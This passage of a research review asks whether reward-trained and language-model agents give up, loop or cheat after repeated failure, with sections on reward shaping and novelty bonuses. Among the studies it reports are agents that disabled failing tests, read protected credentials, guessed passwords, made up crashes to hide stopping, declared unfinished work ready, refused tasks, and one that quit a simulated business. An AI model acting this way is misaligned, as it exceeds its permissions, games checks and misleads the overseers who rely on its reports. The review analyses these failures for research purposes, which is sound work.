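|---|---|---|
| Control versus yoked, eight pairs | 4.02 | 2.76 to 5.16 |
| Same, eight other starting models | 3.02 | 2.47 to 3.57 |
| Same, model with 1.7 billion parameters | 3.90 | 2.29 to 5.51 |
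| Control versus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked versus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |
| Control versus no control, with identical answers | 8.67 | 7.71 to 9.45 |

The copies with control learned faster than copies that had received no reward training. The yoked copies learned about as fast as the untrained ones, so lack of control did the models little or no harm. This is the reverse of the pattern in dogs, where the animals with control did about as well as the unshocked ones and the yoked animals did worse.

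Part of the benefit came from practice. In the first game, the copies with control, unlike their twins, repeated one answer nearly every time. Schulz trained more copies to imitate those answers without receiving the rewards, and they gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, or 88% of the 3.81-point benefit.

The second experiment therefore fixed the answers in advance. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, with no penalty for any answer. The rewards always followed B and then A for one copy, and followed answers chosen at random for the other. The first copy then learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs.

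This rules out a difference in answers, but it leaves open whether control itself matters. Rewards that always follow the same answer push the weights in a consistent direction, while random rewards keep changing the direction. Schulz suggests that consistency alone may be enough, which is plausible because the copies that only imitated answers also succeeded. The second experiment also compared the two kinds of copy only with each other, so some of the 8.67 points could reflect harm from the random rewards.

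Schulz also looked for the source of the first experiment's advantage, using a simplified linear model of each twin. The model combined the twin's starting answers with its plasticity, or how strongly a training step would change those answers. When the twins kept their own starting answers but were given the same plasticity, nearly all the predicted advantage disappeared. When they swapped plasticity, the predicted advantage reversed. So control had changed the twins' plasticity, which an ordinary test of their answers would not detect.

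### What this test left out

A dog that doesn't jump gets no information about jumping, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent likewise gets none about actions it doesn't try. Schulz's new task removed this obstacle, which is the main one a passive agent faces. In the first experiment, each update used the exact expected score, calculated from the probabilities of all four possible answers, so a copy learned from the best answer even if it would rarely have chosen that answer. The experiment therefore measured how quickly a model learns from a signal, but not whether it would have found the signal by itself.

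Avoidance also showed little sign of carrying over to the new task. At the start of the test, the yoked copies were only 2.36 percentage points more likely than their twins to give the new equivalent of A twice. In the first game, the yoked copies had given that answer in 58% of episodes, compared with less than 1% for their twins.

The experiments were also small. Schulz trained only part of each network, for 64 updates, on simple button games with a rule that the model already knew. Schulz suggests that noisy grading in real training might make a model slower to learn later, because the noise makes its rewards depend less on its answers. This is still a hypothesis, and the experiments don't show whether a large model would become passive after thousands of updates without control over its rewards.

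### An artificial circuit against helplessness

In *The Agency Circuit*, Shahid (2026) extends the analogy to a remedy modelled on the rat's brain. One network estimates the agent's "helplessness" by predicting how much punishment it will receive. A separate value represents the agent's sense of control and reduces that estimate. When the reduced estimate passes a threshold, the system overrides the agent and makes a move intended to restore its "sense of agency".

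The test environment is a 20-by-20 grid with a trap in the middle and a goal that gives a reward of 10. An ordinary DQN agent and one with a curiosity bonus spent nearly all of each attempt in the trap and almost never reached the goal. The same DQN agent with the Agency Circuit usually escaped the trap and reached the goal.

The details don't support the explanation in terms of helplessness:

- **The agent can't choose to do nothing.** Its only actions are up, down, left and right. The failed DQN agent shown in the paper moves in a repetitive loop, so it is stuck but not passive.
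- **The intervention is an ordinary random move.** The paper describes small, low-cost movements, such as turning by five degrees, but the experiment used the same four moves that the agent already had.
- **The system knows where the trap is.** It intervenes only inside a predefined trap region, which the other agents have no information about.
- **The penalty is unclear.** The text gives −0.1 for each step in the trap, while a figure gives −2.0.

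The frequency of the interventions is also a problem. The system must wait ten steps after each one, so it forces at most one random move in eleven, or about 9%. The ordinary DQN agent already moved at random 10% of the time at the end of its exploration schedule. If the modified agent kept that exploration as well, up to about 18% of its moves in the trap were random. A fair comparison would give the ordinary agent the same extra random moves in the same region, but Shahid reports no such test.

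The stated rewards also don't explain why an agent would stay in the trap. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there indefinitely at a penalty of 0.1 per step is worth about −10, while wandering outside at a penalty of 0.01 per step is worth about −1. So even an agent that had never found the goal would do better to leave. Shahid argues that repeated punishment makes the agent undervalue every action in the trap, but lowering all the estimates equally wouldn't change which action it prefers.

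The "teleporter" test, one of those on new environments, raises a further doubt. Any action inside the trap sends the agent back to the start. A random move there has the same effect as any other, so the choice of move can't explain the modified agent's high success rate.

Shahid found that performance fell when the threshold was so high that the system rarely intervened. This suggests that the interventions helped the agent succeed in the original trap. But it doesn't show that they worked by restoring a sense of control, because extra exploration in a place the designer had marked as dangerous would have the same effect.

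### "Learned incapacity" in a chatbot

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, applies the analogy to refusals. In one 86-turn conversation, a chatbot gave detailed analyses of other companies and markets but repeatedly declined to assess its own provider, giving reasons such as a lack of access to internal documents. Lee calls this "learned incapacity" and suggests a link with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers.

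Lee presents the term as a metaphor and makes no claim about the cause. This caution is justified because one conversation isn't enough to separate the effects of training from those of hidden instructions, earlier turns or chance. The chatbot agreed that its behaviour was inconsistent, but only after the user had argued the point, and what a model says about itself under such pressure is weak evidence.

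Even if training did cause the refusals, the analogy would fail on its central point, which is control. A model that gets more reward for refusing certain questions than for answering them can control its reward. It has learned which response brings more reward, much as a dog learns to press the panel that stops the shock. On the original theory, the yoked dog learned that no response made any difference.

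Researchers could test the idea by first asking several models questions that differ only in the company named, each in a fresh conversation, to see whether the pattern is real. They would then make the models answer the questions they had refused, to check that they still can. Finally, they would train two copies of a model with the same sequence of rewards, determined by only one copy's answers. If the other copy later refused more often than an untrained copy on a new subject, where answering earned a reward, "learned incapacity" would be more than a metaphor.

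### Which parts of the analogy survive

The best-supported parallel is that an agent without control tends to avoid effort. This follows from how rewards and penalties add up, and Schulz's yoked copies behaved this way. But it requires a penalty for acting, and avoiding that penalty is the right policy while control is absent. Earlier control also benefited both Schulz's models and the animals, but the models learned a new task faster, while the animals gained protection against later shocks.

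The spread of passivity to new situations only partly matches learned helplessness. Che and colleagues' model refused easy questions that it could still answer, much like a dog that could jump but doesn't. But the model's rewards depended on its answers throughout, so it had overgeneralized a lesson about which answers lose reward, rather than learned that its answers made no difference.

These agents have no counterpart to the proposed default passivity or the stress response behind it. No experiment has yet shown that a reward-trained agent, after losing control, explores a new task less than an untrained agent would and so misses a reward it could have found. Until one does, "learned helplessness" only describes how some passive agents behave, and their passivity has to be explained by their penalties, estimates and training signals.

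## Do self-improving and deployed agents give up after repeated failure?

Failure can affect an agent's later behaviour through its weights, through notes it keeps for later tasks, or through the text of the current conversation. Starting a new conversation clears the text, and the notes can be deleted, but only further training changes the weights. If an agent still refuses to act in a fresh conversation with no notes, the cause must be its training or its instructions.

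### Training on majority votes

A model that trains without an answer key needs another source of reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority votes. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered each maths problem 32 times, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer can work at first because that answer is right more often than a single attempt. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and a second in 30%, and half of its answers to the second problem are the same wrong one. Rewarding the most common answer pushes the success rate towards 100% on the first problem and towards zero on the second. The average rises from 40% towards 50%, but the model stops solving the second problem.

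Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a similar reward, equal to the chance that another sample agrees. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = p_i - \sum_j p_j^2$$

If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their advantages are +0.12, −0.08 and −0.18. The most likely answer becomes more likely whether or not it is right, which makes it harder for another answer to overtake it. Learning stalls once all the samples agree, as it does when every answer fails, but when the samples agree the model receives the maximum reward.

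On two of three training sets, Shafayat and colleagues' model did about as well on new problems as a model trained with the right answers. On the third, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as its reward jumped. After the fall, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Stopping training early, based on a small set of problems with known answers, preserved the peak accuracy.

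The voting rule alone doesn't explain why the model gave the same answer to different problems, since a consistent answer for each problem would have earned just as much reward. Giving the same answer to every problem is probably easier for one set of weights to learn.

The collapse can leave much of a model's ability intact. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a 3-billion-parameter model that correctly calculated a mass of 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a mechanics problem after deriving the right formula, and earned the full reward both times. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a collapse during maths training with majority-vote rewards barely affected scores on code generation and general knowledge. Those scores did fall after a collapse in which the model was rewarded for its own certainty.

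Exploration can prevent the collapse, but too much of it can prevent learning. In Hwang and Hwang's model of a problem with ten possible answers, training pulls the policy towards giving every answer equal probability, and an adjustable weight sets the strength of the pull. Below a weight of 0.1, one answer almost always takes over. Above about 0.28, the policy always ends up evenly spread, even if the leading answer was right. In between, the outcome depends on the starting policy. A pull that treats all answers alike also preserves their ranking, so it can't move a right answer ahead of a more likely wrong one. When Hwang and Hwang trained a language model on maths problems with a bonus for rare answers, more right answers survived among its samples, but its accuracy on a single attempt was lower than without the bonus.

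These models produce degenerate output because their reward counted wrong answers as successes, so their scores rose as they collapsed. They did not learn this behavior from repeated failure.

### When the model also writes the problems

In *self-play*, a model writes its own problems and solves them. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to write short programs and predict their output. In some runs, a filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran and gave the same output twice. When predicting outputs, the model earned reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other answers. Pu and colleagues ran the experiment in Python and in a simple artificial language.

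| Solver's reward | Python, filter | Python, no filter | Simple language, filter | Simple language, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the real output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Agrees with its other answers | 67% | 0.2–0.7% | 60–63% | 18–38% |
| Accuracy before training | 14% | 14% | 53% | 53% |

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. That is true in Python, where a program's output can depend on chance. In the simple language, where every program has one definite output, the accurate reward prevented a collapse even without the filter, although the model hardly improved.

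The model's reward for writing a problem was 1 minus the solver's success rate. Because answers were checked against the program's real output, programs with unpredictable output earned the most. The solver then received groups in which nearly every answer failed. That alone should have left accuracy near 14%, but accuracy fell to almost zero. The model used the same weights to write and solve problems, so the updates for writing may have damaged its ability to solve them.

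When the filter let through 5% of the invalid programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 16 to 44 percentage points. But test accuracy held up until the filter let through far more of them.

### Agents that can satisfy their own reward

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents in a small grid world three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need $h_k$ starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The agent's reward is the fall in its total drive $D$:

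$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}, \qquad D_t = \sum_k h_{k,t}^2$$

Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The agent therefore can't earn more than $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ from its needs. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 more. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero.

The main task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach the goal. Only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action learned it, compared with 71 of 80 without. On a second task, none of the 20 runs with the reset action learned, while all 20 without it did. Agents with resettable needs also did worse than agents with no needs. In one comparison on the main task, 11 of 20 agents learned from the goal reward alone, but only 1 of 20 learned when the resettable needs were added.

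Ignoring the goal was a mistake under the stated reward. On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could have reset its needs once or twice, walked to the goal and earned at least 1.46, about twice the cap.

The agents still acted, but their behaviour stayed close to random. They picked up the key in 73–92% of attempts but opened the door in only 14–17%. They used the reset action on 6–27% of steps, compared with 14% for a purely random agent. This behaviour was enough to collect 93–96% of the 0.75 available.

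Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already keeps the needs low, so the agent can learn little from them except when to press reset. Frequent small rewards for pressing it may also obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer didn't test this explanation. All the agents used PPO with nearly the same settings, so changing a setting such as the entropy bonus might change the result.

Metoyer had registered the predictions in advance, and 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. Two of the failures bear on why the agents didn't learn:

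- **A price on resetting.** Metoyer expected that with a penalty of 0.1 per reset, 17 of 20 agents would keep resetting and only 3 would learn the task. Instead, 7 kept resetting and all 20 learned the task. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 learned it.
- **Losing a skill.** Metoyer expected at least 20% of the agents that found the goal and later failed to have partly learned the route first. Only 7 of 77 had. Most agents had reached the goal by chance and never learned from it.

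Metoyer also wrongly predicted that a different exploit, repeatedly dropping and picking up the key, would persist in the second task. By the end of training, only 1 of 80 agents there still picked up the key repeatedly, and that agent also solved the task.

### What agents write down about failure

Many deployed agents keep notes between tasks. A note that a task is impossible could produce the hot stove effect, because an agent that trusts the note would not retry the task and so would never find out that someone had fixed the problem.

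There is little direct evidence that self-improving or deployed agents give up after repeated failure. The closest example comes from *Agon* (2026), which describes a research system made up of several language-model agents. After repeated failed experiments, the agent that assigned the work stopped and waited for a human decision that it didn't need, losing a night of computing time. In other cases, the system declared a project ready to write up while key experiments were unfinished. *Agon* calls the first pattern "learned helplessness", but doesn't report how often it occurred or compare the system with one that had not failed. This agent is also designed to contact the user when another agent fails repeatedly, so it may have been following that rule too readily.

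*MerchantBench* also reports that some agents gradually stopped acting in its 48 simulations of online shops, each covering a year. Some agents reinforced wrong assumptions through their memory. These separate observations don't show that the memories caused the inactivity.

More often, studies find that memory leads agents to repeat a failure. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), none of 126 retries completed a puzzle level, with or without memory, and 79% reached the same dead end as before. In their summaries, the agents recorded what they had tried but attributed the failure to the wrong cause, such as a click that had not registered. None of the 24 summaries contained a different plan, and 15 contained instructions to resume the old one on the next attempt.

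*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) found that 41 of a robot agent's 93 failures reused positions stored in its memory. Successful attempts also reused stored positions, so reuse wasn't always the mistake. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports that 115 of 142 failures resembled a later one, even though the agent had added lessons in between. There was no comparison run without lessons, so this shows only that the lessons didn't eliminate related errors.

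Old successes can also mislead an agent. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents' own outdated experience lowered their success rate by 54 percentage points, to 46%. When the researchers instead gave agents a written history that ended with a check of the stored result, the success rate was 88%. The agents copied this habit, and 84% checked their first change, compared with 30% after their own earlier task.

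*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) suggests that memory does not cause every new failure in agents that have it. In 87 runs, an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all four runs without memory. Only one of the 87 contained a harmful use of a stored entry, and about as many tasks were lost with memory as changed outcome between two runs without it. But this method checks for entries the agent acted on, so it could miss a note that stopped the agent from trying.

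One remedy is to show an agent a lesson only when it applies. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sentry* that agents misapply lessons about failures when those failures are absent, and that removing the lessons from the agent's permanent context improved performance. Their system keeps the lessons in a separate store and retrieves a matching one only after it detects a failure. It saves a new lesson only if the agent recovered from the failure, so it would not store a record of failure alone.

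### Failure within one conversation

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but every failed attempt becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next action. A run of errors can lead the model to give up, because it is evidence that the task is impossible, or to keep making similar errors, because a language model may continue the pattern.

Loops are common, at least in smaller models. *TIDE* (2026) measured how often agents repeated actions in loops and found a rate of 32.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model crossing a frozen lake. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), in which a model had to open a mechanical puzzle box, suggests one cause. A failed move leaves the box unchanged, so the model sees the same scene again, with nothing new to prompt a different move.

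*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents find another route when a tool fails. The agents answered 830 questions by searching among 4,450 functions. The researchers disabled a function that the agent tried to use, reported this in a clear error message and ensured that another solution remained. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. Larger models solved more questions but were no more resilient.

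In most of these failures (53–66%), the right function never appeared in the agent's search results, so giving up wasn't the cause. The agent tried the right tool and then gave up on using it correctly in only 6–14% of them.

Wang and colleagues also removed every working solution, so that stopping was the right choice. Llama 3.3 often stopped before its turns ran out, while Qwen 2.5, a model of similar size, usually kept going. Both received the same kind of errors, so the difference must come from the models. All the models in the study are now old.

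*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) contains the most vivid examples of giving up. Language models were given $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that an order had arrived on the morning of its delivery date, so it failed to restock the machine. It tried to reach a support team that didn't exist and declared the business closed. When the fee continued, it reported a crime to the FBI. Automatic messages kept prompting it to continue. The model refused, then said that no response was possible, and finally stopped replying.

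The model was wrong to stop acting, since waiting for the delivery and trying again would have solved the problem. Each refusal also became part of the text that shaped its next reply, which may be why it never returned to the business.

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but failed in different ways. For about 1,300 messages, one o3-mini run described the tool it was about to use instead of calling it. The run looked inactive because its output was in the wrong format. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales. It could recover because the simulation kept prompting it and it eventually looked at the evidence again.

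Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini without the daily fee. Sales didn't rise, and the model seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. This suggests that charging an agent for delay can keep it working, but each setting had only five runs and the results varied widely.

These transcripts show how a breakdown can develop, but they are weak evidence of how often current models break down. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a successor test that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and other disruptions. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was a major improvement at this task and beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

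Repeated failure within a conversation doesn't reliably make language-model agents helpless. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) recreated a helplessness experiment in which agents could try to escape an unpleasant noise. At first, agents that had lacked control over the noise escaped at least as often as the others. They failed more often only after the researchers added a module that simulated emotions.

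### Carrying on too long, and cheating

Newer coding agents often have the opposite problem and keep trying when they should stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles to solvable software repair tasks. Some obstacles, such as a file the agent had no permission to change, needed outside help, while others cleared after a retry. The researchers gave each agent 80 steps in total and marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed help.

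In one example, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 5 to conclude that only someone with higher privileges could unlock a folder. It kept trying to write to the folder, tried to gain those privileges and read protected credentials, and disabled the failing test. It stopped only when it ran out of steps.

Chen and colleagues compared runs of eight models with and without a tool for handing the problem to a human. The table covers obstacles that needed outside help.

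| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Saw enough evidence that it needed help | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Further actions after that point | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Stopped within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Ran out of steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords and tampering with tests. Even without the new tool, agents could end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified. The tool came with instructions to use it for problems the agent couldn't fix, and those instructions may account for part of the effect.

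Chen and colleagues found that every unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence, and they argue that persisting too long drives agents to unsafe workarounds. The timing is weaker support for this than it seems, because agents reached that point after about 7.5 steps on average, with roughly nine-tenths of the available steps still to come. An agent also has little reason to guess a password before it meets a locked file. The better evidence is that agents made fewer unsafe requests when they could hand off the problem.

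Chen and colleagues also attribute the persistence to training that rewards completed tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two GPT-5.6 models never ran out of steps, even without the new tool, while Kimi K2.5 ran out in more than 73% of runs. The team didn't train any models, so its results don't show which part of training makes the difference.

With the new tool, agents in ten runs handed the task over without having fixed anything, even though the fault was temporary and would have cleared after two failed attempts. Nine of those runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, but an automatic reminder of the evidence it had already seen raised its handover rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. When a script then removed the obstacle, the model solved 21.8% of the tasks, compared with 7.6% without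 the reminders.

Some agents stop working but hide it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a study in which agents under impossible constraints invented outside problems, even system crashes. Giving them accurate information during the session didn't correct this. Such an agent looks like one with a real obstacle, so someone has to check whether the obstacle exists.

### What decides between quitting, looping and cheating?

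How an agent explains its failure affects what it does next. The vending agents treated a late delivery as a disaster and quit, while the puzzle agents blamed a missed click and repeated the same plan. But a correct explanation isn't enough to make an agent change course, since nearly all the coding agents had seen what was blocking them and many continued anyway.

The available rewards also matter, if the agent learned from similar situations in training. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for passing a task's tests and $h$ for honestly reporting that it is stuck. Carrying on leads to a proper solution with probability $p$, and tampering with the tests makes them pass with probability $s$. If effort carries no penalty and nobody detects the tampering, the agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting when $h$ is the largest of the three, carrying on when $p$ is, and tampering when $s$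 is.

When the reward counts only passed tests, $h$ is zero, so stopping honestly never beats the alternatives. If the task needs outside help, $p$ is also zero, and tampering is the best choice if it has any chance of passing the tests. If tampering can't work either, all three choices earn zero reward, and the agent has no reward incentive to stop looping.

Setting $h$ to 0.3 makes an honest stop better than tampering that works less than 30% of the time. But the agent would also give up on every task it has less than a 30% chance of solving, much as a penalty for wrong answers teaches a model to abstain. A designer can avoid this by rewarding a handoff only when the agent needed help. That requires knowing which tasks the agent can't solve. Chen and colleagues knew this because they had created the obstacles themselves.

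## Can reward shaping and exploration bonuses get a passive agent moving?

When an agent earns nothing until it finishes a long task, a designer can add smaller rewards along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. Careless shaping can replace one useless behaviour with another. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the cyclist rode in circles around its starting point.

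Suppose an agent 10 steps from a goal earns +1 for each step closer and nothing for a step away, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. If it shuttles back and forth forever, it earns 1 on every second step, for a discounted total of about 50. Walking straight to the goal earns less than 10 from the bonus. If the reward for reaching the goal is less than about 49, the agent earns the most by never reaching it.

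### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that removes this incentive. The designer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which reflects how promising it is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

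The theorem states that the best policies with this bonus are exactly the best policies without it. No other form of bonus guarantees this in every environment. To see why it holds, add up the discounted bonuses over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each step's bonus adds a term that the next bonus subtracts, so only the first and last potentials remain. The designer must set the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends. If the attempt never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks the last term to zero. Either way, the bonuses add $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

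Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. At distance 10, the bonuses are:

- **One step closer:** $0.99 \times (-9) + 10 = +1.09$
- **One step away:** $0.99 \times (-11) + 10 = -0.89$
- **Standing still:** $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = +0.10$

Stepping away and back now earns $-0.89 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 0.20$, the same as standing still for two steps, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth.

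The guarantee also limits what shaping can do for a passive agent. When electricity costs the ball-fetching robot 0.03 per step, the trip is worth −0.03 and waiting is worth 0. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both, so the robot should still stay at its dock. Shaping also has no effect on GRPO if each answer gets a single total score, because every answer in a group gains the same amount.

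### Why standing still earns a bonus

The +0.10 for standing still comes from discounting. The agent's potential is 10 below the goal's, and delaying that shortfall by one step makes it count for 1% less, or 0.10. An agent that stands still forever collects $0.10/(1-0.99) = 10$. An agent that walks to the goal also collects 10 in bonuses, plus the reward for arriving, so walking is still better, as the theorem requires.

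But a learner doesn't know these totals at the start. Suppose its value estimates all begin at 0 and move a tenth of the way towards each new piece of evidence. After one wait, its estimate for waiting is 0.01 and everything untried is still at 0, so it waits again. An accidental step closer would raise that action's estimate to 0.109, which is higher than the estimate for waiting during the first ten waits, but not after that.

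Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that the bonus affects a value learner's choices exactly as if the designer had added $\Phi(s)$ to its initial estimates. A potential of minus the distance therefore has the same effect as starting with pessimistic estimates. Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

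Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, propose shifting the potential by a constant. Adding $c$ to the potential of every state except those where attempts end changes the bonus for each step that doesn't end an attempt by $-(1-\gamma)c$. With $c = 20$, a step closer to the goal earns +0.89, a step away −1.09 and standing still −0.10. The best policy stays the same, but the learner no longer gets an early reason to wait. In general, an action's estimate rises on its first update only if the shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)$ times the initial estimate. The shift should put the reward for progress above that threshold and the reward for standing still at or below it.

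The drawback is that the shifted potential can penalize the learner for reaching the goal. It is 19 one step from the goal and must drop to zero on arrival, so arriving earns −19 plus the goal's own reward, or −18 if that reward is 1. Müller and Kudenko show that the incentive to finish has to come from the task's own reward, which limits how large the potential can be. Using $1 - \text{distance}/20$ as the potential solves the problem here, because the last step then earns $1 - 0.95 = +0.05$ and standing still at distance 10 earns −0.005.

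Müller and Kudenko tested shifts of the potential in Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car received −1 per step, and the potential was its speed. Only two of the shifts they tried solved the task reliably, and the better one added 1 to the reward at every step, which cancelled the penalty. In a grid world with the same penalty, the agent in some runs kept returning to a place where a time limit had once ended an attempt. The shift had made the potential strongly negative, so any ending earned a large bonus.

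### A potential has to point along a real path

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. The agents could see only the area around them. One group's shaping potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another's used the length of the shortest walkable path. A third group got a bonus for approaching the goal in a straight line, with no deduction for retreating. Each row of the table covers ten runs.

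| Extra reward | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early attempts that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Potential, straight-line distance | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Potential, walkable path | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Progress bonus without deductions | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

Without shaping, most failures after the early phase were timeouts, and in 88% of those the agent never crossed the lava line. These agents explored too little, and the path-based potential led them to the gap. The straight-line potential often pointed at the lava and gave no clear benefit. The agents in the last row died least because they spent their time going in loops.

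Both potentials raised the early death rate because dying, like taking an exit, ends the attempt, and the potential then jumps from a negative number to zero. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about +0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earned about +0.12. Over a whole attempt, reaching the goal earns the same total bonus as dying, plus the task reward, but an agent that has never reached the goal has no evidence of this.

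Shaping can also harm an agent that would have learned without it. On an easier grid, with a wall instead of lava and a smaller field of view, all ten unshaped agents learned. With the path-based potential, three of ten looped until time ran out. Their failed attempts collected more undiscounted reward than successful ones did, so the bonus for standing still seemed a likely cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then shifted the potential so that standing still lost reward, but two of ten agents still never learned. The bonus therefore can't fully explain the failures, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the cause unresolved.

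Some agents get stuck because they have to move away from the goal before they can reach it. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) scored failed attempts in a maze by how far from the goal they ended. The agents learned to go to the end of a corridor near the goal and didn't solve the maze in any of five runs. Their remedy runs two attempts from the same start and rewards each for ending near the goal and far from where the other ended. It usually ignores the attempt that ended closer to the goal unless that attempt succeeded, so the agent doesn't settle in the dead end. With this method, the agents solved the maze in all five runs.

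### Rewarding the unfamiliar

A designer who doesn't know the way to the goal can reward novelty instead. A *count-based* bonus depends on $N(s)$, the number of times the agent has visited a situation, and a common form is

$$b(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

Suppose a robot has spent 10,000 steps at its dock, each move has a penalty of 0.01, and $\beta = 0.1$. Another step at the dock earns 0.001, while entering a new room earns 0.09 after the penalty, so a robot that looks only one step ahead will leave. By the 83rd visit to a room, entering it earns less than waiting at the dock. If the robot has visited every room that often without finding a ball, it goes back to its dock and stays there.

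Counting works badly with camera images, which rarely repeat exactly. *Curiosity* methods instead train a network to predict what the agent will see next, and use the prediction error as the bonus. *Random network distillation*, the method behind the above-human score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, uses two networks. The first, $f$, has random weights that never change, and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers, and the bonus is its error:

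$$b(s) = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as the second network trains on them, even when those observations are of failures. Once the robot has seen the closed door often enough, driving there earns almost no bonus, and its behavior again depends on any penalty for driving. Novelty bonuses therefore help only if the agent finds the real reward before the novelty runs out.

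Novelty bonuses can also change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the classical guarantee against this requires a fixed potential, whereas novelty declines during training. While novelty is still high, a strong bonus can distract the agent from the task.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, compared novelty bonuses with rewards for subgoals in a task where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The table shows success rates after 3,000 training attempts, averaged over ten runs.

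| Extra reward | Small room | Larger room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| Random network distillation, weight 0.01 | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| Same, weight 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Same, weight 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Subgoal rewards written by people | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Subgoal rewards written and revised by a language model | 99.7% | 97.6% |

In the small room, the two stronger bonuses made the agent fail at a task it could learn without them. In the larger room, none of the three weights tried worked, but three are too few to rule the method out. The subgoal rewards did far better, but their design relied on knowing that the key and the door matter, and the novelty bonus uses no such knowledge. Because the subgoal rewards were not potential-based, they could also encourage the wrong behavior. An early version written by the language model gave +0.02 for every step forward, and the agent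 walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

### The noisy television

Prediction errors don't shrink if an observation is random. A television in the maze might show 100 pixels that are each black or white by the flip of a coin. The best possible prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25, so the screen yields a bonus of 25 at every step, while a corridor that the agent has learned to predict yields none.

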